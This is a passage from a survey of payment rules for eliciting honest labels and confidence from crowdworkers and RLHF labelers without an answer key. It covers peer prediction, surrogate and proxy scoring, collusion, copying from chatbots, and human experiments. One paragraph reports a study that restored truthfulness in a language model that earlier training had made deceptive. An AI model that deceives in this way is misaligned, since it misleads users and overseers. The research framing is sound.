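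*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment rule for rankings. Each labeler is compared with one randomly chosen peer and paid according to how many pairs of items they both put in the same order. If one labeler ranks four model answers A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. The rule is meant for people who know more than they are asked to report, such as reviewers who have detailed opinions but must submit a ranking. Honesty is an equilibrium under a broad class of statistical models of how people rank things. Honesty also beats other ways the group could coordinate, but only among strategies that don't depend on how the items are labeled. This stronger result doesn't cover labelers who all copy the order on the screen. They would agree perfectly, so a requester should shuffle the items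 separately for each person.

### When labelers care about more than their average score

Most of these rules make honesty pay best on average. That may not be enough to keep labelers honest if the requester pays a bonus only above some score or dismisses the lowest scorers. Suppose two labelers with 80% accuracy answer the same two balanced questions under correlated agreement, and each question is used once for the reward and once for the subtraction. An honest labeler has about a 5% chance of getting the worst possible score, −1. Giving the same answer to both questions removes that risk, so a labeler who expects to be dismissed for a score of −1 has a reason to do that instead of answering honestly.

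Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules with a stronger property, called stochastic dominance. Under such a rule, honesty gives a labeler at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does, assuming that their partner is honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones, whether they are cautious, like taking risks or are working towards a cutoff. Chen and colleagues' ranking rule has this property too.

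A requester can give any rule with a limited range of scores the property by converting each labeler's score into a chance of winning a prize, as in the lotteries for stated confidence. But one win or loss gives very little information about a labeler's work. For output agreement on 100 questions, the lottery makes the result 10 times less sensitive to effort, relative to random variation. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the lost sensitivity by dividing the questions into groups, running a separate lottery for each and averaging the results.

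They also propose a rule called enforced agreement for yes/no questions. Suppose the requester decides that a labeler should say "yes" to five of ten questions. If the labeler says "yes" to eight, the requester changes three of those answers, chosen at random, to "no" and then pays the labeler for matching a partner's answers. Someone who says "yes" to everything has five answers changed at random, and so matches a partner only half the time on balanced questions. An honest labeler with 80% accuracy who says "yes" exactly five times matches a similar partner 68% of the time. The changes apply only to the answers used for payment, so the requester can keep the originals as data.

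In simulations based on real labels for chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores was the cheapest way to produce a given level of effort. The simulated workers always chose the effort that paid them best, but real people may not. The stochastic dominance guarantee also fails when there are more than two possible answers.

### Shared errors that look like agreement

All these rules pay for agreement beyond chance because it suggests that labelers have noticed something real about the item, but what they noticed may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose labelers who know no pharmacology always choose the more confident-sounding answer, which is right half the time. They agree on every shared question and on half of the unrelated ones, so the multi-task rule pays them 50 cents a question. An expert who is always right agrees with them half the time on both kinds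 of question, and so earns nothing.

If a share t of partners are such experts, an expert earns 50t cents and a novice earns 50(1 − t) cents, so experts earn more only if over half of the partners are experts. A requester can fix this by using only verified experts as partners. Novices then earn nothing, but the requester has to pay an expert to judge every question it uses to determine payment.

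Collusion works the same way. Labelers who can message each other might agree to choose whichever answer has more words. They would earn 50 cents a question under the multi-task rule without judging anything, while honest labelers with 80% accuracy would earn 18 cents. Hiding partners' identities makes this harder to arrange, but labelers who copy from the same chatbot coordinate their answers without contacting each other.

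*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to deal with copying. The requester has a language model answer the questions too, then groups them by the model's answer. When comparing answers across unrelated questions, the requester uses only questions from the same group.

Suppose the labelers' chatbot gives the same answers as the requester's model. On questions where the model answered A, every copier also answered A, so copiers agree just as often on unrelated questions in that group as on shared ones, and their pay falls from 50 cents to zero. If the model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, honest labelers with 80% accuracy still earn 15 cents, down from 18. But if the model is right 95% of the time, they earn only 3 cents, because their answers add little to the model's.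 The method therefore works best where people are still much more accurate than the model.

The researchers used four sets of real labels to test how well the method detects cheating. One set contained 10,461 comparisons of model answers by workers on Prolific. The researchers treated the original workers as honest and replaced up to a fifth of them with simulated workers who copied GPT-4's answers, along with varying numbers who answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater.

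| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Adjusted for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing model answers | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| Labeling hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Labeling offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Labeling toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |

The adjustment made a large difference only for comparisons of model answers, the task closest to RLHF. The result is still too unreliable to justify dismissing someone, because a real worker would score below a cheater about 15% of the time. Some of the original workers may also have been careless or have cheated, which would make every method look worse than it is.

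The method depends on the requester using the same model that workers copy from, and requesters seldom know which one that is. When the researchers generated the copied answers with one model and the requester's with another, the copied answers often still matched real workers' answers well beyond chance after the adjustment, so copiers could still earn credit. The researchers also prove that labelers can sometimes earn more than honest ones by combining their own judgment with a chatbot's, for instance by answering "yes" whenever they or the chatbot would. They consider this less realistic than plain copying, but it seems plausible for someone who reads an item with a chatbot open.

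Peer prediction can also score the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward a model's answer for how much it helps a second model predict other models' answers. They used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. It regained most of its lost truthfulness, although the predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. The theory again assumes either shared beliefs or a large and varied group of models.

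### Why higher pay for skill doesn't verify a claim of skill

None of these payments depends on what labelers say about their own skill. If two labelers are 60% accurate and have the same answers and partners, they get the same score even if one claims 90% accuracy and the other says 60%. Scoring stated probabilities against peers' reports requires different rules.

A requester can sometimes use agreement to estimate accuracy and then compare it with the claim. Suppose three labelers answer balanced questions and make independent mistakes. The first agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, while the second and third agree 62% of the time. These rates exceed 50% by 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. By the pay formula, the accuracy a of the first labeler satisfies

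(2a − 1)² = 2 × 0.24 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

so a is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. The requester could now reject the third labeler's claim to be 90% accurate without having a single gold question. But the estimate is only as good as the assumption of independent mistakes. Among novices who all prefer the confident-sounding answer, a perfect expert would look like a coin-flipper.

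Choosing people's partners based on their claimed expertise can encourage lying. If the requester puts self-described experts in a separate group, a labeler with 60% accuracy earns 2 cents a question when partnered with others at 60%, but 8 cents when partnered with real experts at 90%. The experts earn 32 cents, but the labeler still makes four times as much by lying as by being honest. Drawing everyone's partners from the same pool removes that reward, although paying experts a higher hourly rate would still give people a reason to claim expertise.

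## Scoring confidence without an answer key, and asking how much evidence lies behind it

Most of the peer-prediction rules pay labelers for choosing an answer. A requester who weights votes by confidence needs probabilities, but the quadratic rule can score a probability only once someone knows the right answer. A second labeler's judgment can replace the right answer if the requester corrects for how often that labeler is wrong.

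### Correcting for a fallible reference

Suppose labelers judge whether the drug doses in a model's answers are safe. One labeler reports q, the probability that a dose is safe. Another simply answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the requester uses this as the reference answer. If the reference labeler is wrong 20% of the time, someone who is 70% sure that the dose is safe should expect the reference answer to be "safe" with probability

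0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

Under the ordinary quadratic rule, they would do best to report 62%. Someone who is certain would do best to report 80%.

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion. They use two error rates: e1 is the chance that the reference answer is "unsafe" when the dose is safe, and e0 is the chance that it is "safe" when the dose is unsafe. Let S(q, safe) and S(q, unsafe) be what a proper scoring rule would pay if the requester knew the truth. The surrogate rule pays

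[(1 − e0) × S(q, safe) − e1 × S(q, unsafe)] / (1 − e0 − e1) if the reference answer is "safe", and
[(1 − e1) × S(q, unsafe) − e0 × S(q, safe)] / (1 − e0 − e1) if it is "unsafe".

To check that the errors cancel, suppose the dose really is safe. The labeler then gets the first amount with probability 1 − e1 and the second with probability e1. In the average, the terms multiplying S(q, unsafe) are −(1 − e1)e1 and e1(1 − e1), which sum to zero. S(q, safe) is multiplied by (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0, which equals 1 − e0 − e1 and cancels the denominator. The average therefore equals S(q, safe). The same steps give S(q, unsafe) when the dose is unsafe.

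With both error rates at 0.2 and the quadratic rule, a report of 70% would earn 91 cents if the requester knew the dose was safe and 51 cents if it knew the dose was unsafe. The surrogate rule pays (0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 51)/0.6 = 104 cents when the reference answer is "safe" and (0.8 × 51 − 0.2 × 91)/0.6 = 38 cents when it is "unsafe". The table shows other reports by a labeler who is really 70% sure.

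| Report | Average without the correction | Surrogate pay if reference is "safe" | Surrogate pay if reference is "unsafe" | Surrogate average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 cents | 75 | 75 | 75.0 |
| 62% | **76.4** | 94 | 54 | 78.4 |
| 70% | 75.8 | 104 | 38 | **79.0** |
| 90% | 68.6 | 126 | −8 | 75.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 133 | −33 | 70.0 |

The last column matches the average payments under the quadratic rule with a real answer key. But individual payments vary more and can be negative, so a requester who can't fine people has to add 33 cents to each. In this example, the requester would need about three times as many questions to measure a labeler's average score as precisely as with an answer key, or about 30 times as many if the reference labeler were wrong 40% of the time.

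The requester also needs the right error rates. Suppose it assumes both are 20% when they are actually 10%. A labeler who is 70% sure then does best by reporting 77%, and anyone more than 87.5% sure does best by claiming certainty. If the true rates are instead 30%, the labeler who is 70% sure does best by reporting 63%.

### Estimating the error rates

A requester with some gold questions, which have known answers, can use them to measure the reference labelers' error rates, then score everyone on questions without known answers. When there are no gold questions, Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from how often labelers agree. At least three people report the probability that each dose is safe. The requester converts each report to "safe" or "unsafe" by a random draw, so a report of 70% becomes "safe" 70% of the time. To score a labeler, the requester uses one of the other labelers'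 draws as the reference answer.

Suppose 56% of single draws are "safe", two labelers' draws are both "safe" on 40% of questions, and three are all "safe" on 31.04%. If P is the share of doses that really are safe, and labelers make independent mistakes, then

P(1 − e1) + (1 − P)e0 = 0.56,
P(1 − e1)² + (1 − P)e0² = 0.40,
P(1 − e1)³ + (1 − P)e0³ = 0.3104.

These three equations have three unknowns and two solutions. In one, 60% of doses are safe (P = 60%) and both error rates are 20%. In the other, 40% of doses are safe and both error rates are 80%. To choose between them, the requester has to know whether more or less than half of the doses are safe.

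This is a problem for comparisons of two model answers. If the requester shuffles their order, the first answer is better exactly half the time. In an earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) suggest adding some questions with known answers so that the split is no longer even. Questions with more options are harder still, because the requester has to estimate how often labelers confuse each option with every other option. There are eight unknowns with three options and 15 with four.

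Most peer-prediction rules make honesty pay best only if other people are honest too. Under the surrogate rule, with enough questions and labelers, honesty pays best whatever the others do, provided that each person follows the same approach on every question and the reference answers contain some information about the truth. If everyone else always says "safe", e0 is 1 and e1 is 0, so the denominator is zero and the rule pays nothing. With real data the denominator can also come close to zero by chance, which would produce enormous payments, so Liu and colleagues pay nothing in that case either.

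### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Like the peer-prediction rules, this method goes wrong when labelers share mistakes. Suppose they judge the safety of doses by how confident the model sounds. The model sounds confident in 60% of its answers, and each labeler misjudges its tone 20% of the time. The requester would see the same 56%, 40% and 31.04% as before. The estimated error rates of 20% would be correct for tone but could be badly wrong for safety.

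A pharmacologist who is certain that a confidently described dose is unsafe is then scored against a reference answer that is "safe" 80% of the time. Truthfully reporting a 0% chance that the dose is safe earns nothing on average, while falsely reporting 100% earns $1. Asking more labelers doesn't help. Liu and colleagues prove that agreement among four or more people adds nothing to the three equations. They also say that no payment rule can ensure honesty without an answer key if labelers can use side information to coordinate.

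Gold questions would provide the true average error rates, but a labeler who can tell which doses will mislead the others would still gain by reporting what the others will say. As with the multi-task rule, the remedy is to compare labelers only with verified experts.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 sets of past predictions with known outcomes, covering geopolitics, trivia and art prices. In nine sets, the correlation between people's surrogate scores and their scores from the real outcomes was above 0.8. Of the people whom the surrogate version of the quadratic rule placed in the top 10%, 40% were also in the top 10% when scored on the real outcomes, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random.

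The surrogate scores also made people look better than they were, understating their errors by about 20%. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because a wrong answer looks right when other people give it too. The original sets had at least 18 answers per question on average, far more than the one to three labels typical of the RLHF projects described earlier. When the researchers cut the number of answers to four or five, the correlation was generally weaker but still exceeded 0.5 in more than half of the sets.

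These tests show how well the scores measure accuracy, but not whether the rule makes people more honest, because nobody in the data was paid according to it. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scoring in a live project that collected forecasts about scientific claims, including some whose truth the researchers would never learn. They cautioned that without the right answers they couldn't say much about whether they had found the best experts.

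### Scoring against the group's forecast

Proxy scoring replaces the yes/no reference with a probability. The rule in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) pays 1 − (q − r)² dollars, where q is the reported probability and r is an estimate of the true one. The estimate can be noisy as long as it is right on average. Suppose the true probability is 70% and r is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. A report of 70% always earns 99 cents, while a report of 80% earns either 96 cents or $1, for an average of 98 cents. Overstating the probability by 10 points therefore costs 1 cent on average, the same as under the ordinary quadratic rule.

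Witkowski and colleagues take r from the group's own forecasts. They average the forecasts and push the result away from 50%, because people with separate pieces of evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If the average is m, the proxy is

r = m² / [m² + (1 − m)²],

which turns 70% into 84%. To see why this helps, suppose a large group answers "safe" or "unsafe" and 20% get each question wrong. The average is 80% for safe doses and 20% for unsafe ones, which the formula turns into 94% and 6%. A labeler who is 70% sure of a dose then does best to report 68%, instead of 62% if the requester used the plain average. But the formula doesn't adapt to the group. If 40% of the labelers are wrong, the best report falls to 58%, whereas the surrogate rule would still reward 70%.

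Like output agreement, proxy scoring rewards blind agreement, because everyone earns the full dollar if they all report 100%. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a proxy made from the group's forecasts will be slightly biased in practice.

Their test used data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected geopolitical forecasts for US intelligence agencies. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, and measured how often scores on 30 questions would identify the better forecaster in a pair. After allowing for luck, they estimated that scores based on real outcomes were right 82% of the time and proxy scores 73%. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because a single real outcome is a noisier standard than a group's forecast.

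Proxy scores also did better than surrogate scores in some of Liu and colleagues' comparisons with only four or five predictions per question. A requester with few labels per item might therefore use proxy scores to estimate who is accurate, but should be wary of basing pay on them.

### Ten cases or a thousand

Two labelers can report the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a requester wants to know how often a model's programs pass their tests. Ann has seen 7 of 10 programs pass, and Ben has seen 700 of 1,000 pass. Both honestly say that the next program has a 70% chance of passing.

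The difference matters when the requester combines forecasts. Suppose Cara has seen 100 other programs, and 30 passed. Pooling Ann's and Cara's cases gives 37 passes in 110, or 34%. Pooling Ben's and Cara's gives 730 in 1,100, or 66%. A requester who knew only the percentages would average 70% and 30% to get 50% both times.

Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, prove that no payment based on one pass or failure can reveal this difference. Ann and Ben expect the same outcome with the same probability, so every possible report earns them the same on average. But they disagree about two programs in a row. If the next one passes, Ann will have seen eight passes in 11 and Ben 701 in 1,001. The chance that the next two both pass is therefore

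0.7 × 8/11 = 50.9% for Ann, and
0.7 × 701/1,001 = 49.0% for Ben.

Statisticians write these beliefs as Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300). In general, someone whose probability p is based on n cases should put the chance of two passes at p² + p(1 − p)/(n + 1). A requester who learns both probabilities can solve for n.

Frongillo and colleagues' own rule asks instead for the chance b that the two results will be the same. It pays the logarithmic score for the first forecast plus a quadratic score for b. For outcomes that are either a pass or a failure,

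n = (1 − b) / [b − p² − (1 − p)²].

Ann's answer should be 61.8%, which gives n = 10, and Ben's should be 58.04%, which gives n = 1,000.

These gaps are so small that lying costs almost nothing. If a quadratic score pays up to $1 for an estimate of the chance of two passes, Ann loses 0.04 cents on average by giving Ben's answer. The maximum payment would have to be about $2,800 for the lie to cost her $1. Asking whether the results will match reduces that maximum to about $700.

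Honest rounding can also ruin the estimate. If Ben rounds 58.04% to 58%, the formula gives an infinite number of cases. Ann's report would give the same result if she calculated the chance of a match as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, a natural mistake that treats the 70% as exact. In whole percentages, a report of 60% implies 20 cases and 59% implies 41, but someone with 100 cases and someone with 1,000 should both report 58%.

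The difference is easier to see with more outcomes. The last column of the table gives the chance that unusually few of the next 100 programs will pass.

| Cases behind the 70% | Next two both pass | Next two have the same result | Fewer than 60 of the next 100 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.9% | 61.8% | about 23% |
| 100 | 49.2% | 58.4% | about 6% |
| 1,000 | 49.0% | 58.0% | about 2% |

With a $1 quadratic score on the last question, giving Ben's answer would cost Ann about 5 cents, more than 100 times as much as before. But once the outcomes are known, the requester has 100 cases of its own, 10 times as many as Ann had. So the question is most useful when the requester has to act on the forecasts before the outcomes are known and can settle the payments afterward.

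A single outcome can be enough to elicit how much evidence lies behind an estimate if the outcome is a count. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of volunteers who report how many birds they see per minute. A volunteer who expects two birds per minute should be less sure of the exact number after watching for five minutes than after 100. A requester could use the same approach for the number of errors in a model's next report by asking for the expected number and the expected value of its square.

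These methods require labelers to start from the same beliefs and to have seen different cases. If Ben's 1,000 programs included Cara's 100, pooling their evidence would count those 100 twice. The methods also suit rates better than single facts, because a labeler who is 70% sure of one drug's maximum dose has no run of similar outcomes to predict.

### Paying labelers to name someone more expert

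A second opinion could change Ann's 70% a lot but would hardly change Ben's. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies similar reasoning to machine predictors. It uses forecasts that spread their weight over several possible probabilities to decide whether a system should answer, abstain or send the case to one of several experts with different costs.

Labelers may themselves know who should see a question next, but most pay schemes give them no reason to hand it over. Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2012), in *Task Routing for Prediction Tasks*, pay people both for improving a forecast and for passing it to someone who can improve it further. Let s0 be the proper score of the starting forecast, s1 the score after the first labeler's update and s2 the score after the second's. In the simplest version, the first labeler earns

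(1 − α)s1 + αs2 − s0,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the choice of successor. If the second labeler is the last, they earn s2 − s1.

Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, α is ½ and the requester uses the quadratic rule. The first labeler knows a little and moves the forecast to 60%. They can pass it to a colleague who knows nothing more, or to an expert who will move it to either 90% or 10%. If everyone is well calibrated, the average scores are 75 cents for the starting forecast, 76 cents for the first labeler's and 91 cents for the expert's.

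- Passing the question to the uninformed colleague earns the first labeler 76 − 75 = 1 cent on average.
- Passing it to the expert earns them ½ × 76 + ½ × 91 − 75 = 8.5 cents, and the expert earns 91 − 76 = 15 cents.

So the labeler earns more by admitting that someone else knows better. Honest updates and good referrals form an equilibrium if people care about average earnings and know how much information everyone else has. For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues designed versions in which people need to know only about others within a few links of them.

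In simulations with 100 people, about 10% were experts with 46 pieces of evidence each, and everyone else had one. Showing a question to 10 people chosen at random would have collected at most 55 pieces on average. In one well-connected network, the simplest rule collected 181 pieces after 10 people had seen the question, and a version that looked up to three steps ahead collected 259. The simulated people always made the referral that paid them best. Real labelers who work alone online may not know any experts.

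The rule is also open to collusion. In the example, the first labeler and the expert together earn 23.5 cents on average. If they are friends, the first labeler can report 0% instead of 60%, so the expert gets credit for a larger improvement. The first labeler loses 9.5 cents, but the expert earns 51, and their joint pay rises to 41.5 cents. Collusion is harder if labelers recommend only a type of specialist and the requester chooses the person.

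Zhang and colleagues assume that the requester eventually learns the right answer. If the requester never does, a surrogate score could replace the real one without changing the average payment, because the payment only adds and subtracts scores. The reference answer would have to come from someone outside the chain whose mistakes were independent of the mistakes of the people in it.

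## How real people respond to these payment rules

People may misunderstand a payment rule, distrust it or care about something other than the money, so they may not report honestly even when honesty is proven to earn the most. Experimenters can check whether reports are honest only if they know what an honest report would be. Some give participants the exact probability they should report. Others ask whether participants recognize made-up names and terms.

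### Explaining the binarized rule

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, which turns the quadratic rule into a lottery for a prize, in this case $8. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red, such as 80%, and then had to report that chance. Students who understood the task could answer honestly by repeating the number on the screen.

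All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Five groups of about 60 received different amounts of further information.

| What students learned about the payments | Reports that differed from the known chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% |
| A short description of how the prize draw works | 24.5% |
| The description, plus the chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
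| All of the above, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |
| Only the chances they had earned, shown after each round | 21.7% in the first two rounds, 34.2% in the last two |

Students who saw the chances of winning tended to move their reports towards 50%. If the chance of red was 80%, an honest report gave them a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Reporting 70% changed these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue. Hedging is still tempting because it gives up only 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, and with an $8 prize it costs an average of only 8 cents. One student stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

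The calculator helped, so some students had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. But a further experiment suggests that many people dislike the honest option. Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of chances as lottery tickets, without asking them to state a probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they usually chose a more even pair instead.

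The same distortion affected people's judgments of their own ability. Danz and colleagues had 142 other students add two-digit numbers and then report how likely they were to rank first, second, third or fourth in a group of four. When students weren't shown the payment numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women with the same performance. Showing the numbers moved men's reports towards an even spread, which left a gap of 4 points that could easily be chance. A requester who showed labelers these numbers could therefore miss real differences in their confidence.

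Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the center. A reanalysis can't show that new participants would behave the same way, but the original researchers found a similar effect when they tested the ordinary quadratic rule on 120 students online. Showing students the payments raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

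Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, offer some support for the binarized rule. They repeated Hossain and Okui's comparison of it with the quadratic rule, but gave each person only one of the rules, and the original results held up. This is compatible with the finding that the binarized rule produces many false reports, since it can do so and still do better than the quadratic rule.

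These results don't show that paying for accuracy is useless, because even the students with the fewest false reports could win $8, and Danz and colleagues had no group on flat pay. They cite earlier experiments in which people paid for accuracy gave better reports than people who weren't. Online comparisons are less encouraging. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) compared the binarized rule and a version of the matching-probability method with simply asking people, and found that both paid methods took significantly more mental effort. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared the same two rules with a flat fee, and found that people took the least time under the flat fee.

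A requester who uses a scoring rule should therefore tell labelers, truthfully, that accurate reports give them the best chance of the bonus, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students in the group with the least information asked for it. But this approach may stop working in a long project. Students who saw their chances after each round were making false reports as often as the fully informed group within four rounds, and labelers who see their bonuses every week could learn just as much.

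Danz and colleagues are uneasy about a rule that works best when people don't know how it works. They suggest asking for less precision and making the reward for honesty more obvious. A requester might ask only whether a labeler is at least 80% sure, by offering the choice described earlier between a guaranteed 80 cents and $1 for a right answer.

### Claims to know things that don't exist

A labeler who claims expertise in an unfamiliar subject is like someone who claims to recognize an invented scientific term. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) gave people lists of brands, historical figures, scientific terms and similar items, and a third of the items were made up. The Bayesian truth serum pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. The scoring didn't depend on knowing which items were fake.

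The first experiment had 133 participants in university laboratories. In the truth-serum groups, the top-scoring third won $25 each. In the other groups, a randomly chosen third won $25 each. Half of the participants also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognized. The second experiment, with 117 students online, raised this bonus to 25 cents and showed people their earnings after each item.

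| Payment | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for honesty or for claiming items | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus for each item claimed | 14% | 16% |

When people got no bonus for claiming items, the serum cut claims to know real items by only 1 point in the first experiment and 4 in the second, so it didn't just make people say "no" more often.

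Weaver and Prelec had told the truth-serum groups that an MIT professor's new scoring method rewarded honesty, so people might have responded to this claim rather than to the payments. To check, the researchers paid 27 people by their truth-serum scores without explaining the scores or asking for honesty. These participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed no more than the group that had heard the explanation. The sample is small, but the result suggests people can learn from the payments alone.

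The stakes favored honesty by design. In the first experiment, someone who claimed every item would have earned about $4.17 more in bonuses, which is less than the $8.33 expected value of a one-in-three chance at $25. When a language specialist can gain $2,800 by posing as a doctor for 40 hours, a requester would need prizes hundreds of times larger to keep the same balance.

The serum also works only if most people are already honest. When the researchers calculated scores for the group that received only the 10-cent bonus, claiming an invented item scored 0.23 on average and denying it scored 0.08. Exaggeration scored higher because it had become more common than people predicted. If most labelers already inflate their claims, a requester who introduces the serum could be paying them to continue.

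The serum also did not correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of people paid only under the serum still claimed to know "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that sounds like "interjection".

Two other studies suggest that the serum can make people more candid about their intentions and past conduct. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 114 people voted on whether to donate $4 each to a US arts agency. In a hypothetical vote, 76% were in favor, compared with 44% in a binding vote and 47% in a hypothetical vote with the serum. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists anonymously. Truth-telling incentives led more of them to admit to questionable practices, especially those they considered harder to defend. The researchers couldn't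 verify the admissions, but psychologists had little reason to confess falsely.

### When groups learn to agree

Players reacted very differently to an older form of peer prediction. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,988 MTurk workers for a game in which children visit a random house on Halloween. One kind of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly received a candy and told a clown which kind it was. Versions 1 and 2 had three players, and the clown paid each player by comparing their claim with that of one other player, chosen at random. Versions 3 and 4 had four players, and each player's pay depended on the claims of all three others. Each group stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw a summary of the others' past claims.

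| Version | Average pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all always name the same candy | Games that settled on a fixed pattern of claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, on a three-to-one split | None |
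| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

In the first two versions, players could earn more by ignoring their candy and all naming the same one, and many groups managed this without being able to talk. The last two versions were meant to prevent this and stopped most groups from doing it, but they didn't make the players honest. Many seemed to answer almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out the more complicated payments.

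In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. In versions 1, 3 and 4, only 15% to 20% did. But the people on flat pay also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so some of their honesty may have come from having nobody to copy.

Players could also answer honestly with unusually little effort, since they could see their candy. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where an honest answer takes much more work than a strategic one. A labeler on flat pay who has to read two long medical answers can save time by clicking at random. The experiment is a reason to avoid paying small, fixed groups for agreement, but it isn't evidence that flat pay produces careful work. It also didn't test the multi-task rule, which subtracts the agreement people could reach without looking at the questions.

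The instructions may explain part of why one kind of peer comparison worked in the recognition surveys and another failed here. Weaver and Prelec told most of their truth-serum participants that honest answers would earn them more, and didn't show them the formula. Gao and colleagues showed players the full payment table and stressed that they could claim either candy. As in the urn experiment, people who studied the payments found reasons to answer untruthfully.

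Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial schemes for online workers analyzing the content of a source. Workers were more accurate when they had financial incentives and were also asked to think about how their peers would respond. Most other schemes had weak effects, and accuracy depended heavily on how hard the task was. This result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether workers became more honest or just thought harder. It suggests that a requester should test the wording of a bonus as well as its size.

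### Cheaper ways to encourage honesty

The simplest approach is to assure people that their answer won't affect their pay. Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) came across the effect of this by accident while interviewing paid participants about using chatbots for mental health for *Chatbots in Disguise*. One man gave vague, plausible answers for nearly 25 minutes. The interviewers then told him his story didn't seem to fit and added, "You're going to get your payment either way." He admitted he didn't use the tools much.

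This is a single case, and the interviewers had also confronted him, so the confrontation rather than the assurance may have changed his mind. The assurance also came only after he had lied to get into the study. A requester can give the same assurance about stated confidence, but not about a degree that the job requires.

Asking about skills before people know which ones are wanted can help at that earlier stage. The same man explained that people read a study's description, have ChatGPT play a suitable participant and rehearse its answers. A job advertisement that lists the required expertise lets people prepare in the same way. When Hydock hid the requirement among a dozen background questions, far fewer people contradicted their earlier records. A requester could likewise ask new labelers about 20 subjects before announcing any project, although experienced labelers may guess that claiming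 more subjects brings more work.

Honesty pledges cost almost nothing, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Weaver and Prelec compared a signed oath with the truth serum among 70 people who also earned 15 cents for every item they claimed to know. Those who signed the oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the serum. Every participant had either the oath or the serum, so the experiment can't show whether the oath had any effect. An earlier study found that oaths made people's bids more truthful, but its participants couldn't earn money by lying. A pledge may therefore improve honesty more among people who would otherwise overstate their knowledge through carelessness or vanity than among those who want a better-paid job.

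Feedback can help or harm, depending on what people learn from it. In the urn experiment, students learned that a report near 50% was a safe way to win. In the recognition surveys, people learned that claiming an invented item usually lost them money. Neither experiment trained people to judge their own accuracy. A requester could try that by showing labelers a record such as "you were right on 70% of the answers you gave at 90% confidence", without mentioning the bonus.

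### How to test a payment rule

None of these experiments compared payment rules for labelers of AI outputs who were rating their own skill. Shah and Zhou's tests on MTurk used tasks such as recognizing dog breeds, and the Prolific experiment with AI answers varied the gold questions rather than the way people were paid. A requester therefore needs to run its own trial:

1. Randomly assign each labeler to one payment scheme. Three useful schemes are flat pay with an assurance that confidence won't affect it, a scoring rule with a plain statement that accuracy pays best, and the same scoring rule with all the numbers.
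2. Set the amounts so that average pay is about the same in each group. Otherwise, better reports may simply reflect better pay.
3. Mix the same hidden gold questions into everyone's work, and ask for confidence on every answer.
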